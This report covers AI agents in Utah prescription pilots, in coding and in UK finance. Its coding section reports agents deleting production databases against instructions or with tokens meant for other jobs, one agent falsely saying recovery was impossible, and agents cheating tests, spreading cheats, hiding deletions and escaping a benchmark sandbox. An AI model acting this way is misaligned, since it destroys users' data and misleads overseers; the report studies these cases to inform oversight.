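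The first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted, including psychiatric medications and birth control. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacist. Once a group of drugs has had 250 renewals, and the state agrees, the AI can send renewals in that group directly to the pharmacist. Physicians then check a random sample of about 10%, according to Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now*.

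The rule originally required 250 renewals in total, so routine blood-pressure prescriptions could have unlocked a drug that the system had hardly ever handled. DevStyleR reports that in a separate pilot for mental-health medication, the AI must agree with the reviewing physician in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, and then in 99% of the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards.

These thresholds are good at catching frequent errors but much worse at catching rare ones. If 250 reviews find no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. After 1,250 clean cases, it could still be as high as about 0.24%. If reviewers check a 10% sample, they would see an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals only about once in every 10,000 renewals.

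On the other hand, reviewing everything defeats much of the purpose. According to Mondaq, a renewal costs $4. If we assume a physician's time costs $150 an hour, that fee pays for 96 seconds of it. In terms of the sum above, the first phase keeps $p$ low but makes $C$ so high that there may be no gain left, and the company has to earn permission to use a cheaper check.

About three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses when they tried to trick the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical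 licensing board signed a letter of concern. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The 12-month agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision.

The programme has nevertheless grown. Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, have refill pilots, and Nolla Health has permission to let its AI diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams and other topical medicines. The programme still excludes emergency care and unstable patients. When choosing what to test, the office is more reluctant to allow a use if a mistake could do serious or lasting damage, which is close to the last term of the sum.

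Utah has not settled who pays when an AI prescription harms a patient. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and patients can still sue, but it is unclear whether the company behind the AI would be liable in the way that a prescribing doctor normally is. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Each company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers its AI or set aside the means to pay claims itself, so an insurer or the company has to estimate the cost of the AI's errors before courts have ruled on liability.

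## Coding agents: deleted databases and gamed tests

Coding agents have a much longer record of errors than agents that prescribe drugs, because programmers use agents more than anyone else and often describe their accidents in public. An insurer pricing coverage for a prescribing agent has almost no past errors to go on.

### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed data on everyday use comes from Claude Code. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from the user's instruction until the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was steady and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks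 it came partly from users trusting the agent with more ambitious work.

By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and although the figures are consistent with it, they could also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks. They also don't show whether people interrupt the turns that most need it.

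Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Over the period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in operating software are often harder to undo because they can affect live systems.

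Claude also judged from the transcripts whether users got what they wanted. "Verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, changes committed to the project or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Produced code, user in a software-related occupation | 34% | 89% |
| Produced code, user in another occupation | 29% | 88% |
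| User a novice at the task | 15% | 77% |
| User at intermediate level or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Knowledge of the task mattered much more than having a programming job, which made little difference. Anthropic counts an accountant who has never used Python as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. Many sessions left no hard evidence of success or failure, so the low verified rates don't mean that most sessions failed. Anthropic also cannot see whether anyone used the code. Because a passing test counts as evidence, a session in which the agent gamed the test could count as a verified success.

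### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, tested Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs programs from plain-language requests. During the experiment, which lasted 12 days according to NDTV, Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. The agent then deleted the production database, the live one that holds a company's real data.

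In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him was never to touch the production database. But the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the software did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in the development environment, where programmers try out changes, had been able to delete live data.

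The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the project back to an earlier state because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, rollbacks included database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and "panicked instead of thinking", and scored the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. This account doesn't settle the matter, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has access to the cause.

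Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He also announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollbacks, and building a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. These changes mostly limit what the agent can do and make its mistakes easier to reverse, and they don't depend on the model getting better at following instructions.

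### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months later, a similar accident happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway.

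The agent had been doing a routine job in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when its login details didn't match. It searched the local files for another way in and found an access token, which works like a password for software. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and had not realised it could also delete stored data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume. Railway didn't ask for confirmation and kept the volume's backups inside the volume itself.

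Early coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, described months of customer data as lost. Railway later recovered the data and added a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about the details, because some come from the agent's written confession. Crane also had reason to emphasise his suppliers' failings.

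### The model's error and the missing limits

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did wrong | Deleted data during a freeze, then wrongly ruled out recovery | Used a token meant for another purpose and deleted a volume without checking what it held |
| Missing permission limit | An agent in development could change live data | A token for web addresses could delete storage |
| Missing barrier | Only an instruction enforced the freeze | Railway deleted the volume at once, without confirmation |
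| Backups | Available, though the agent denied it | Stored in the volume that the agent deleted |

In both cases the agent behaved badly, and an ordinary permission limit would have stopped it. Companies had good reasons to use such limits long before they had agents, because tired employees can also delete databases by mistake. In the earlier cost calculation, a better model lowers the probability of an error, and permissions and backups lower the loss when one occurs.

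Relying on the model alone becomes harder as the number of actions grows. If a company's staff run 500 sessions a day, with four instructions per session and ten actions per instruction, its agents take 20,000 actions a day. If one action in 100,000 were destructive (an invented rate), that would mean one every five days on average. Watching the agents and interrupting them would not help much against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

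Agents with tight permissions will get stuck more often. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token because it was stuck. Limits therefore have to hold against an agent that is actively looking for a way to finish its task, and a forgotten token in an unrelated file can let the agent get around them.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions. The model rated 79% of all the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The complaints are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a session in which nothing went wrong, so these figures can't give a rate per session.

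### Passing a test without doing the job

Agents can also take destructive actions to meet a target. In one test by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models for safety, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It met the target by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. Besides writing the expected answers into the program, as in the gift-card example, a coding agent may alter the test or find a solution that the testers did not mean it to see. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the latter "solution contamination". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, an institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, reports that agents sometimes cheat even while mentioning the rule against it in their written reasoning. It quotes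 one researcher's finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Cheating is hard to count because an agent that cheats successfully appears to have completed the task. UK AISI, the British institute that also studied the spread of agent tools, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model reads the full record of each attempt and flags violations. Because the model can miss some, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

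Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has the broadest recent comparison, covering 20 models on 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

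| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
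| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, just below Gemini 4 Neon's score. An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but it would be a serious problem for a company whose work resembled that scenario.

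Gray Swan keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them, but this secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what counted as cheating. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Gray Swan's rates are for individual models, but coding agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one agent cheats. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

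Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong. For example, a test for an addition program might expect two plus two to equal five, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment for the test's inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated. Software flagged suspected cheats, and in nearly all the experiments, language models that were not told the experimental condition checked them.

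When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Adding that sentence to the instructions for lone agents led 30 of 68 to cheat, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after Vaid removed it.

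Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat had a larger effect. This experiment varied how many such cheats appeared in a shared record, with 78 agents in each condition:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in this experiment, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. But the same model cheated in some of Gray Swan's scenarios. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models' rankings seem to depend heavily on the setting.

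Agents probably copied the cheat both because the "accepted" label worked as permission and because the cheat showed them how to pass. The acceptance sentence led agents to cheat even when there was no cheat to copy, which supports the first explanation. But when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. So even a cheat that has been caught can lead other agents to cheat if they can read it.

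It is less clear whether the habit carries over to new work. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest, but Vaid did not control which agents had a cheating neighbour beyond planting the first cheaters. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from only one problem and is weaker than the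 evidence from the small teams.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that agents cannot see and so cannot write answers for.

The experiments have other limits besides the networks. About 80% of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a faulty test that no honest program could pass. Real projects also contain faulty tests, but usually alongside many sound ones. The results show how readily some models copy a cheat, but they don't measure how often a first cheat appears in a working company.

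### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

The problem affects more than one developer's models. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running both companies' models took unauthorised actions online and showed signs of deception in a British safety evaluation.

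## How much authority UK financial firms give to agents

The most common agents in British finance are coding assistants and general office tools, and few firms let an agent trade or make payments. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. It is the central bank's fourth joint survey of AI in the sector with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

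DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey that received 196 replies from banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

### Four levels of autonomy

The survey asked what the agents could do. The table's last column illustrates each level with an invented example of a bank investigating suspicious card payments.

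| Level | What the agent may do | Share of full respondents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Inform or recommend, while a person decides | 80% | Suggests that a clerk freeze a card |
| Action within set limits | Carry out actions that fit predefined rules | 46% | Freezes a card when a payment meets listed conditions |
| Conditional autonomy | Act by itself, but get a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | Runs the whole investigation, and asks before closing an account |
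| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | Chooses which accounts to investigate and acts on what it finds |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have agents at several levels of authority. More than half of the firms that had agents let at least one of them act rather than only advise.

With 105 respondents, 2% is two firms. Even if the sample were random, which it was not, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. Firms interested in AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it, which would push the 80% up. The firms were also describing themselves to their own regulators, so they had a reason to sound careful. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and caution against close comparison with earlier surveys.

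Like the McKinsey survey, this one counts firms, so it doesn't show how much work the agents do.

CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found agents at 62% of financial firms in June 2026, and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". If the word covers any agent that can act within limits, the British figure is at least 46%.

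The University of Cambridge's CCAF surveyed firms worldwide for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Over half were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond pilots, according to *An eye on AI in financial services* by the law firm Burges Salmon, which thinks most of the 21% are financial technology companies with specialised products.

The 2% is not directly comparable with the 2% in the previous British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), so we can't conclude from the matching numbers that nothing has changed. The earlier figure was the share of AI uses, across all kinds of AI, that were fully autonomous, while the new one is a share of firms and covers only agents.

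### Who decides on a trade

Firms are most cautious about letting agents move money or settle a customer's case. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to be using agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. But 16% already used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% expected to within the year.

The banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater also say they do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times* of 13 November. Practitioners had given a similar account to the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) cites the board's review as evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

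Even agents that only do research, the survey's lowest level of autonomy, can have a large influence on what firms buy. If an agent reads 500 company reports overnight and shows a trader the three most promising, the trader still approves every purchase but never looks at the 497 companies the agent ruled out. If many firms use similar research agents, their traders could end up buying the same shares, even with a person approving each order.

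### Why plentiful data is not enough

Firms have good reasons to be cautious about using agents for trading, even though trading looks close to ideal under the conditions for a suitable task. Software can carry out every step, and each trade produces a measurable profit or loss, often within seconds. Firms have also let conventional programs place orders without individual approval for decades, so they don't object to automation in general.

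One is the size of the losses. A firm usually can't undo a completed trade and can only make the opposite trade at the current price. In the earlier cost calculation, the average loss per uncaught error is high, and a single very bad one could bring down the firm.

Another is personal liability. British regulators require financial firms to name senior managers responsible for each important area of the business, and can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, applied this to AI in a 2024 speech, warning that heads of trading would bear the responsibility if an AI strategy went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. A head of trading who gives an agent more authority takes on a personal risk, while much of any extra profit goes to the firm.

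The firm's own risk department also has to approve agents. The Bank held roundtables with firms in late 2025, and RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) attributes slow deployment partly to cautious risk staff and traditional model validation. In validation, specialists test a model before the firm relies on it. This works well for a formula that always gives the same answer to the same question, but less well for an agent that may take a different route each time, especially if a supplier can update the underlying model after the tests.

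The numbers themselves also contain less information than they seem to. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of $\mu$ per year, and its results typically vary by $\sigma$ from one year to the next. After $T$ years, the uncertainty in its average result is about $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. By the usual rule of thumb, the firm can tell skill from luck once the average is at least twice that uncertainty, which requires

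$$T \geq \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

This comes to 16 years for an agent that beats the market by 5% a year, give or take 10%, and 100 years if the advantage is 2%.

Measuring every day instead of every year doesn't shorten the 16-year wait. With about 250 trading days in a year, the firm gets 250 times as many results. But the average daily gain is only 1/250 of the annual one, while the typical daily variation is $1/\sqrt{250}$ of the annual variation. If the days are independent, the larger number of results exactly offsets the smaller gain relative to variation. The firm would learn very little about whether its agent is any good even if it recorded a million prices a day.

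This problem is much smaller for some kinds of trading. A firm that makes thousands of small, unrelated trades a day can have results that vary little relative to its average gain. If it gains 10% a year, give or take 5%, one year of results is enough. Carrying out orders that a person has already chosen also gives quick feedback, because the firm can compare the price it paid with the market price at that moment. If firms start to give agents more authority over trades, they will probably have the best evidence for doing so in these kinds of trading.

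Even steady results can mislead, because crises are rare. Consider a strategy that earns £1 million in a normal year and loses £20 million in a crisis, with a 10% chance of a crisis each year. On average it loses £1.1 million a year, since

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1.$$

But it has a 59% chance of going five years without a crisis, and during that time it would look reliably profitable. An agent trained on records from calm years would learn to favor such strategies. Recent profit is a proxy for long-run profit, and this strategy does well on that proxy until a crisis comes. Utah's prescribing pilots have a milder version of the problem, because 250 error-free renewals reveal little about rare errors. Utah can collect more cases in a few months, but a bank could wait years for a crisis to test its agent.

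Firms can test agents against past crises. This helps, but there have been few crises, and the model's training data may include accounts of how each one ended. A replay of old prices also can't show how other traders would have responded to the agent's orders.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A firm that tightly controls its agents may still have little control over the technology they run on. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, according to DIGIT. They provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35%.

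These suppliers in turn depend heavily on a few cloud and computing providers, or are those providers themselves. The three largest accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. That share does not show how much work each provider does or how easily a firm could switch, but it suggests that a failure at one of them would reach many firms at once. Breeden cites the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 as an example of how a software fix can itself cause disruption, and in November the Bank pointed to recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft.

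Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. This gives less protection than it appears to, because the checks are not independent. If 20 banks each accept the same supplier's test report, a mistake in the report affects all 20.

In the survey, 34% of firms named limited transparency into outside AI systems as a constraint on using them, and 40% named information security and resilience. Cyber risk was the system-wide danger that worried firms most. About 57% rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber attacks as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. Firms' own controls are incomplete. While 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported leakage testing and periodic reviews.

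Britain has a law for this kind of dependence, the critical third parties regime. It allows the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, to designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. Financial regulators can then oversee the services it provides to the sector. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee that scrutinises the Treasury, complained that these powers were "sitting unused". The Treasury designated five further suppliers on 17 November.

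In the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee welcomes the designations but judges that the regime would only partly address some of the risks from the most advanced AI. A regime for critical suppliers is well suited to outages and cyber attacks, but less suited to an agent that stays online and gives every bank the same bad advice, which might go unnoticed for some time.

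### Can a person approve every action?

Most firms keep control of their agents by having people make or approve the important decisions. But Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank conference in Sintra on 30 June 2026 that firms probably can't count on having a human in the loop for everything an agent does. She added that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that firms may need more sophisticated governance.

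The arithmetic supports her. If an agent proposes 2,000 trades a day and a person spends two minutes on each, the reviews take about 67 hours a day, more than eight full-time reviewers could do. The firm could tell reviewers to spend ten seconds on each trade, but they would then catch only the most obvious errors. Prices would also move while the trades waited for review.

Breeden still said that, for regulators, a human must be responsible for an AI model, and she compared models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's report *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). A person can be responsible for an action without approving it. For example, a head of trading can be responsible for 2,000 trades she has not seen, as long as she sets the limits, chooses what to monitor and can stop the agent. The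 survey's second level, in which agents act within set limits, already works this way.

The Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills for the FCA and published in July 2026, describes a spectrum of human roles, from "operators", who use AI to help with defined tasks, to "observers", who monitor systems that act continuously within boundaries. The review predicts that the industry will move quickly along this spectrum, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. Based on the survey's figures, most British firms are still near the operator end.

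The Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, concluded at its 19 November meeting that firms should test and monitor whether agents stay within their objectives, constraints and regulations "rather than assuming such alignment". This is a demanding standard, since only around half of firms in the industry report ongoing monitoring of their AI. The committee also called for strict access controls, which would have prevented both of the database deletions described earlier.

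### Harm that no single firm causes

Even if every firm controlled its own agent well, the agents could still do damage together. Suppose a market can absorb £200 million of sales in an hour without a large fall in price, and each of 12 firms limits its agent to selling £50 million. Four agents can sell up to their limits without trouble. If all 12 react to the same news and do so, they try to sell £600 million and the price drops sharply, even though every agent has done what its owner wanted and stayed within its limit.

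The committee has become more specific about this risk over the year. In March 2026, it saw little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". In November, it judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited, but warned that similar responses to the same information or incentives could speed up deposit withdrawals and investment shifts, leaving firms and authorities less time to react. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) notes that this could happen even if each system works as its owner intended.

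Hall had given a similar warning earlier in the month. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports him saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, the ease of buying or selling without moving the price much.

Some exchanges already have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move. Breeden asked whether markets also need a kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and whether designers could write public policy aims into agents' objectives. Before deciding, the Bank is working with other central banks on Project Logos, which studies herding in a simulated market. A kill switch would also stop some traders who were trying to reduce their risks.

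### Whether the existing rules are enough

In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) sees no need to rush into new rules and considers the FCA's outcomes-based approach the right basis. Under that approach, the rules set the results a firm must achieve, such as fair treatment of customers, and mostly leave the method to the firm. A bank that wrongly refuses a customer's claim breaks the same rule whether a clerk or an agent made the decision.

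There are good reasons for this. Breeden cites an estimate that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, so a detailed rule about agents could be out of date before it took effect. The survey also suggests that firms are already careful. They have kept trades and payments almost entirely under human control without a rule requiring it, probably in part because they know who would be blamed if one went wrong.

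But firms are cautious because they fear their own losses and penalties, so their caution protects other people only where a firm can expect to pay for the harm. In the example of the 12 sellers, no firm has broken its limit, and it is hard to say which one should pay. The fall in price also harms investors who had nothing to do with any of these firms. A rule about each firm's outcomes barely covers this case. Mills partly agrees, since he expects the risks to shift towards system-wide harm.

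Existing rules can also be unclear about what a careful firm should do. Firms at the Bank's roundtables wanted updated expectations on testing, according to RegAlert, whose summary also recommends minimum standards for outside AI providers. In *Agents of Change* (2026), the trade body techUK asks for shared guidance on governing agents and more transparency from suppliers. Its members sell much of this technology, so it has an interest in fast adoption. Clearer rules could speed adoption up, because a risk department that doesn't know what the regulator expects may refuse a useful agent.

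Regulators have so far chosen guidance over new law. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, consulted on sound practices for AI in June 2026. The resulting 12 practices include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. The board cannot make law, so the practices only take effect if national regulators and firms follow them. They mostly cover what a firm does internally. In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, which suggests the regulator no longer sees agents as a matter for financial firms alone.

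The Financial Policy Committee takes a position somewhere between Mills's and Breeden's. It calls existing governance "an important foundation", but says that firms' controls will have to evolve and that the authorities must assess whether safeguards for the whole system are adequate. It wants quick answers on who is accountable when an agent acts for a consumer. It has not proposed a specific new rule for agents inside financial firms.

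Waiting is reasonable while few agents can trade, but only if regulators find out in time when that changes. From 18 March 2027, firms will have to report their important dependencies on outside suppliers in a common format. The committee's plans include no similar requirement to report how much authority agents have. The Bank and the FCA rely on their survey for that, which first ran in 2019 and has since come out in 2022, 2024 and 2026. At that pace, the next one would come out in 2028.

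## Trading agents in simulated markets

Few firms let an agent trade without a person's approval, so most evidence about how large numbers of trading agents would affect a market comes from simulations. In some simulations, language models copy each other less than people do and keep prices closer to what an asset is worth. In others, all the agents in a market make the same mistake at once, or simple learning programs earn cartel-like profits without communicating. The outcome depends on the model, its instructions and, above all, the information the traders share.

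### Following the crowd

Herding means copying other people's trades instead of acting on one's own information. It can push a price far from an asset's value, because other traders can take each copied purchase as new evidence that the asset is worth buying. In a US Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated a 2009 experiment by the economists Cipriani and Guarino on 32 finance professionals in London.

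Participants trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is correct 70% of the time. Everyone also sees the history of purchases and sales. Participants trade one at a time, and after each trade a computer resets the price to its best estimate of the asset's value. They have to say in advance what they would do with either signal, which shows whether the signal affects their decision.

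The experiment has two treatments, which differ in how much information the computer infers from each trade. In the first, it assumes that every trader has a signal. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches 84 after two. A trader who then gets a blue signal should value the asset at 70 and sell, because this bad signal cancels out one of the two good ones. The best strategy is to follow one's own signal, whatever the earlier trades were.

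In the second treatment, the computer's price reflects an 85% chance that nothing has happened to the asset, in which case it is worth 50 and the trades are random. Two purchases therefore raise the price only to about 58. But any trader with a signal knows that something has happened. By the experiment's formulas, a trader should value the asset at about 69 after those purchases, even with a blue signal, so copying the earlier buyers is profitable.

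Hansen and Lee ran both treatments with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. The table shows the models' decisions, averaged across all four.

| Decision | People, treatment 1 | Models, treatment 1 | People, treatment 2 | Models, treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, stay out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
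| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stay out whatever the signal | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The third row covers both herding and its opposite, trading against the crowd regardless of the signal. In the first treatment, all of the models' decisions in that row went against the crowd. The models never herded in either treatment, although herding would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions in the second.

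The agents' independence came partly from a mistake, which was to ignore what earlier trades revealed about other traders' signals. In one session, the price had fallen to about 16 after four sales in a row. An agent with a blue signal bought anyway, reasoning that the signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, which gave it an expected value of 30. Nearly two thirds of the models' written explanations relied on the signal alone in this way.

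Agents instructed to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits behaved much like the others, and so did agents whose winnings were worth nothing or a million pounds a unit. Behaviour changed when Hansen and Lee told the models, round by round, when herding was the profitable choice. In the second treatment, these agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Herding would have been profitable in 82% of their decisions, up from 37%, probably because copied trades make the history more lopsided and give the next trader a stronger reason to copy. A bank would tune its agents for profit as far as it could, so the zeros in the table may not describe the agents it would actually use.

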